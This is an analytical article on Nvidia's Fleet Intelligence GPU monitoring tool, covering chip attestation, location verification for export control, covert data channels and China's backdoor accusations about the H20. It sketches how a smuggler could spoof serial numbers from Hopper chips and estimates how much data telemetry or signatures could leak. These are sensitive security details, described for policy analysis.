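A measured delay is much harder to fake, and Nvidia's service could measure it directly by timing how long the chip takes to return a signed reply to a challenge. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent stores the address of a server that supplies nonces, the one-time random numbers used as challenges in attestation. The delay would help locate the chip only if it were short. Light can travel to the opposite side of the Earth and back in about 0.13 seconds, so a slower reply could come from anywhere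 on the planet.

Nvidia supports attestation in this tool only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H20. For a Hopper chip, the agent reports a serial number that the chip has not signed. A smuggler could presumably leave one server in Malaysia with an altered agent that keeps reporting the serial numbers of chips already in China. An inspector would have to visit the site to notice. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that it does not rely on the tool alone.

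### Is the report minimal?

Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a location check needs. The check needs a chip's identity, an answer about whether the chip is in the permitted region, and a signature. Fleet Intelligence also collects about 50 measurements per GPU. At 64 bits each, one minute of measurements from one GPU has room for 12 encryption keys. If malicious software chose every bit, the 4,000 chips in the earlier example could send about 840 gigabytes a year, most of a one-terabyte model.

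This is a result of using a maintenance tool for export control. An engineer looking for failing GPUs needs temperatures and error counts every minute, but an export officer does not. Nvidia lets customers send much less by leaving out measurements and events, switching off individual components, and sending data as rarely as once a day. A customer that turned off everything except the inventory and attestation would send something fairly close to a location report, though the inventory would still contain server names and network addresses.

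It is unclear whether Nvidia will accept such a reduced configuration from the neoclouds that have to run the tool. Since version 1.6, the agent has reported to the service how often it takes measurements, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, so Nvidia could notice if a customer made it measure less often. A neocloud that cares about secrecy should get the permitted settings in writing before installing the tool.

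### Can the customer read what leaves?

A customer can mostly check what the agent itself sends. The published code carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute it. The package page (NVIDIA, 2026) points to instructions for building the agent from source, so a customer doesn't have to trust a ready-made copy. The sample files a customer can save show only what the agent collects while offline, so a careful customer would also build a copy that saves each outgoing message just before encrypting it. A week of saved messages would show whether Nvidia's list is complete.

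The daily attestation is harder to check. A customer can read the chip's measurements, but the signature could send Nvidia, which installed the keys, a hidden message of the kind described earlier. If the signature scheme uses a random number, as most do, 4,000 chips could hide about a million bits a day in their attestations. This would require malicious firmware, and nobody has shown that Nvidia's firmware is malicious. The customer cannot remove a hidden message without invalidating the signature, so its only remedy today is to turn attestation off, which would also deprive the inspector of its best evidence.

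### What rests on closed code

NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows GPU readings passing through Nvidia's driver, a management library and a monitoring program called DCGM before they reach the agent. Nvidia has called DCGM open source, but the agent needs a DCGM package with "proprietary" in its name, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*.

| Layer | Published? | What an independent inspector would need |
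|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Time to read and build each version |
| DCGM, management library and driver | Partly | The missing source code, and builds that others can reproduce |
| GPU firmware | No | Source code, and a way to confirm which version is installed |
| The chip | No | The layout, and chips to take apart |
| Nvidia's cloud service | No | Access to its servers, its logs and its rules on who may see customers' data |

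The inspector's worry is that the agent can pass on false readings even if its own code has no faults. The host's worry is that the driver or firmware could send data out without involving the agent. That second risk has existed as long as the chips have, and installing or removing Fleet Intelligence does not change it. The Chinese regulator asked about the layers that Nvidia has not published, so publishing the agent's code does almost nothing to answer its question.

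A host can test the lower layers from outside by disconnecting the agent, recording all traffic that leaves the building for a few weeks, and looking for messages that none of its own software sent. This would expose a driver or chip that regularly reports to someone, but not data hidden in traffic the host expects or a function that waits for a rare trigger. Checking the firmware properly would require the proofs and matching builds described earlier, which no outsider can produce without Nvidia's source code.

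### The accusation and the denial

It was reasonable for China's regulator to ask whether the H20 has a backdoor. The chip's firmware is closed, the company that signs it is subject to American law, and American lawmakers were openly proposing that such chips report their location. Those facts show that a backdoor would be possible and that some people might want one, but they are not evidence that one exists. To show that, the regulator would have to demonstrate a channel through which data leaves the chip or a command enters it.

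Nvidia's denial can't settle the matter either, because the company would issue the same statement if its chips were clean or if an employee had planted something without its knowledge. The denial also covers only hardware. Nvidia wrote that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology" in the same December 2025 post that announced the monitoring software, and software on the server can report a location even if nothing in the chip does. The denial also doesn't cover later firmware updates, especially if Congress has passed a tracking law by then.

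The regulator's question raises suspicions of both location tracking and a kill switch, and there is better evidence against the tracking. A chip that regularly reported its position would have to do so over its owner's network, and many of Nvidia's customers watch their outgoing traffic closely. Somebody would probably have noticed by now, so the fact that nobody has reported such traffic is fair evidence against routine tracking by the hardware. It is much weaker evidence against a dormant kill switch, which need not send anything until someone uses it.

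A Chinese owner of H20s can reduce both risks without settling the dispute by keeping the chips on a network with no outside connection, where they cannot report a location or receive a command to stop. This is feasible for training but awkward for a service that answers customers over the internet. Isolating the chips would not protect against a shutdown timer built into them.

### Does a location check widen the attack surface?

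Nvidia argues that building control functions into chips increases the attack surface, meaning everything an intruder could try to exploit. The argument is strong for a remote shut-off, because anyone who steals the right key could shut chips down even if the design is flawless.

The objection to kill switches and backdoors is weaker for a location check, which needs neither. James Petrie, one of the designers of the guarantee processor, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows that the chips already hold the key the check needs. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers hosted on Google's cloud to measure the delay. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 such servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Fleet Intelligence also weakens the objection, since it already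 has newer chips sign something every day.

Using an existing key still carries risk, because the chip needs new code to answer outside servers within milliseconds, and outsiders gain a new way to send it messages. The reply holds for hardware, but Nvidia can still argue that every new program brings its own flaws.

The release notes for version 1.2 of Fleet Intelligence list changes that stopped outsiders from reaching the agent when it runs in a container, tightened access to its files and fixed several checks on its encrypted connections. Such repairs are routine in new software, and the notes include no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws. The data the service collects is a larger worry. Since version 1.1 it has compared each machine with Nvidia's database of known security flaws, so an intruder who broke into the service could learn each server's name, network address and missing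 security fixes. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

A location check that sent one signed answer a week would not create such a database. Nvidia's attack-surface argument therefore applies more strongly to its own tool than to the narrow check that supporters of the Chip Security Act have in mind.

### Evidence that would move each side

China's regulator could make its case with a recording of unexplained traffic from an H20, or with an input that makes the chip reveal data or stop working. It would have to publish the firmware version and the steps so that a laboratory in another country could repeat the test on its own H20. A photograph of an unfamiliar circuit would be weaker evidence, because chips contain many circuits that public documentation does not explain.

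Nvidia could make its denial more credible by publishing the source code of the firmware that handles keys and outside messages, so that others can build it and compare the result with what is on their chips. If trade secrets rule that out, it could show the code to laboratories that its Chinese customers help to choose. Neither step would prove that there is no backdoor, but either would leave only the silicon and the rest of the firmware as places to hide one. Chipmakers rarely publish firmware, so Nvidia's refusal so far is not a sign of guilt.

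Nvidia could support its concern about the attack surface by naming a specific flaw that a location-only check would introduce, ideally one it has used to break the H100 demonstration. Supporters of the check could publish the demonstration's code and invite outsiders to attack it. They should also show that a busy chip and an idle one send the same replies at the same times, because a check that revealed the workload would confirm hosts' fears.

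Fleet Intelligence needs less, and Nvidia could do all of it without a new chip. It could explain how the service works out a location, state who inside the company and the US government can see it, and offer a location-only mode for customers who are required to use the service. A Malaysian cloud company would learn more about its actual exposure from the first two than from another statement about backdoors.
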